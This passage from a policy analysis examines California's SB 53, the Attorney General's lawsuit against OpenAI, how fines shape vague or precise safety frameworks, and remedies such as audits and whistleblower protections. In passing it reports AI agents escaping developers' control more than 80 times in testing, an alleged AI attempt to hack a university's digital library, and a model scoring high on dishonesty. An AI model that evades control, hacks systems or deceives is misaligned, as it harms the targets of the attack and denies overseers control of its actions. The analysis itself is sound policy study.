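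### The lawsuit California did bring

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. But the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits.

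The older laws have practical advantages. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total could reach $250 million if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation. That law also lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

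According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53's incident reports might never have revealed this figure, because Cal OES had concluded that the act did not require a report even on the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's introduction does not define losing control, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

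The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

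### What a broken promise costs

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly the rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching when Gallagher wrote in spring 2026. It can write either a precise promise that it has a 20 percent chance of breaking or a vague one with only a 2 percent chance of a provable breach. The table uses the maximum fine in each jurisdiction and assumes one violation.

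| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine, precise promise | $200,000 | $120 million |
| Expected fine, vague promise | $20,000 | $12 million |
| Saving from being vague | $180,000 | $108 million |
| Saving if regulators punish one provable breach in ten | $18,000 | $10.8 million |

California's fine is too small to explain by itself why a developer would write a vague framework. A company of this size takes in $200,000 about every five minutes, and could easily spend that much on lawyers to revise the framework. The fine would matter more if a court counted each day of a breach as a separate violation. The expected fine on the precise promise would then rise to $20 million for a breach lasting 100 days.

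The fine would also do little to make a company keep an expensive promise. If keeping it meant a one-week delay to a product that brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, and the company never recovered that week's sales, it would lose about $38 million.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect how a company writes its framework, but the table makes the incentive to be vague look stronger than it is. Fines apply to violations of the AI Act, and a company could break a promise in its framework without violating the Act. Signatories also send the AI Office their full framework, so a vague public summary gives them little protection from the regulator. The Code also calls for measurable risk tiers, which a vague framework may not provide.

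Gallagher complains that Anthropic's compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding protections to them. Fines explain at most part of this omission. Anthropic published the framework months before the EU could impose penalties, and a possible $1 million fine seems a weak reason to leave out binding protections. Anthropic may have been anticipating the EU's penalties, or it may have wanted to stay flexible as its models changed.

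### Private suits, investors and reputation

Other legal risks could easily outweigh SB 53's fines. Only the Attorney General can sue for those fines, but private groups can try suing under other laws. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the year's loss-of-control incidents, including an alleged attempt to hack a university's digital library. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

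They may well lose, since this law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. But if such an order cost the company in the example a month's revenue, even a 1 percent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about $17 million, more than 80 times the expected SB 53 fine.

Securities law matters more when developers prepare to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was doing in August. Investors can sue if a company's misleading statements inflated the share price. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so a 1 percent fall after news of a broken safety promise would reduce its value by $7.3 billion. Investors could recover only part of that, and they would have to prove that the statement was misleading and caused their loss. This risk gives a company good reason to check its factual claims, but also to make fewer promises.

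Reputational effects are harder to predict. *California is instituting new compliance obligations*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists lost goodwill among AI users as a risk of breaking SB 53. Officials outside California can also react to bad publicity. The Alabama Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI over its safeguards after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency.

Bad publicity probably does the most harm to developers that make specific promises. Critics could accuse OpenAI of crossing its Critical threshold because it had published one. They would struggle to make the same case against Amazon, which promises only "appropriate safeguards". But vagueness can also damage trust. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the Hugging Face attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

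### Requiring more precise promises

One remedy is to set a minimum level of detail for frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, lists the detail of frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A rule could require each commitment to state what triggers it, which test the developer will use, what the developer will do, and who decides. OpenAI would have had to specify whether every High cyber model needs misalignment safeguards or only those that score above a certain level on a named autonomy test. Either version would have made the February dispute much easier to settle. Because the rule would apply to every large developer, none could gain an advantage by being vague.

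The main objection to a precision rule is that AI changes too quickly for legislators to choose good tests. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has said that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. Companies could also satisfy a precision rule by setting easy thresholds. xAI set a 50 percent limit on dishonesty, and one of its later models scored 49 percent.

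Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but does not think companies should either. He points to accounting as an alternative, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American companies under SEC oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. This seems better than asking legislators to choose test scores. But no such institution exists for AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

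### Auditors, employees and official guidance

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. In the Codex dispute, an auditor with enough access, unlike outsiders, could have examined how OpenAI's experts decided that the model lacked autonomy and whether the company had read its framework the same way before the release. But a yearly audit might come months after the model went on sale, and the auditor would still have to decide what the ambiguous words meant. An audit against a weak framework is also easy to pass, and Gallagher expects this would be true of Anthropic's compliance framework.

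*Trust but Verify* also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. So far, California has relied much more on trusting developers under SB 53 than on verifying their claims, and it has had to use subpoenas to investigate OpenAI.

Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, including one writer now at Cal OES and another at Anthropic. These moves do not make their recommendations wrong, but they are relevant when judging the report's case for leaving companies so much discretion.

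Whistleblowers could supply evidence that an auditor would miss. OpenAI's defence depends on what it meant when it wrote the framework, and an employee who had seen earlier drafts might know whether its account is true. But even with SB 53's protections, whistleblowers risk their careers, and a vague framework makes it harder for them to be sure that the company broke the law. Stronger protections would therefore work best if frameworks were also more precise.

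Regulators could also explain how they read common phrases, or answer a developer's questions before a release. California gave up its most direct way to do this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General write rules on the act's definitions, but the final version leaves the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature. The Attorney General could still publish informal guidance, but companies might copy its wording into their frameworks, much as listed companies copied risk factors that the SEC had not criticised. Examples of inadequate promises would be harder to copy than a model paragraph.

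### Whether disclosure is enough

Some critics think all these remedies are too modest. Johnston calls SB 53's requirements a very low floor, because a company can adopt any safety plan it chooses and change it at will, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies will drop commitments once they become inconvenient, since the investors who pay for expensive training runs will not accept lower returns. On this view, a more precise framework would only make it clearer which promises a company had abandoned. Bonta's lawsuit targets what OpenAI did in testing as well as what it told the public.

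*Trust but Verify* defends starting with disclosure because regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives governments evidence for better rules later. The report calls SB 53 a first step and expects further laws, so it disagrees with the critics partly about timing.

The case for waiting is stronger for some risks than for others. Researchers still don't know how to measure a model's ability to manipulate people, so a legal threshold written now could easily be bad. But after the Hugging Face attack, legislators don't need another year of reports before requiring secure test environments for models that can hack.
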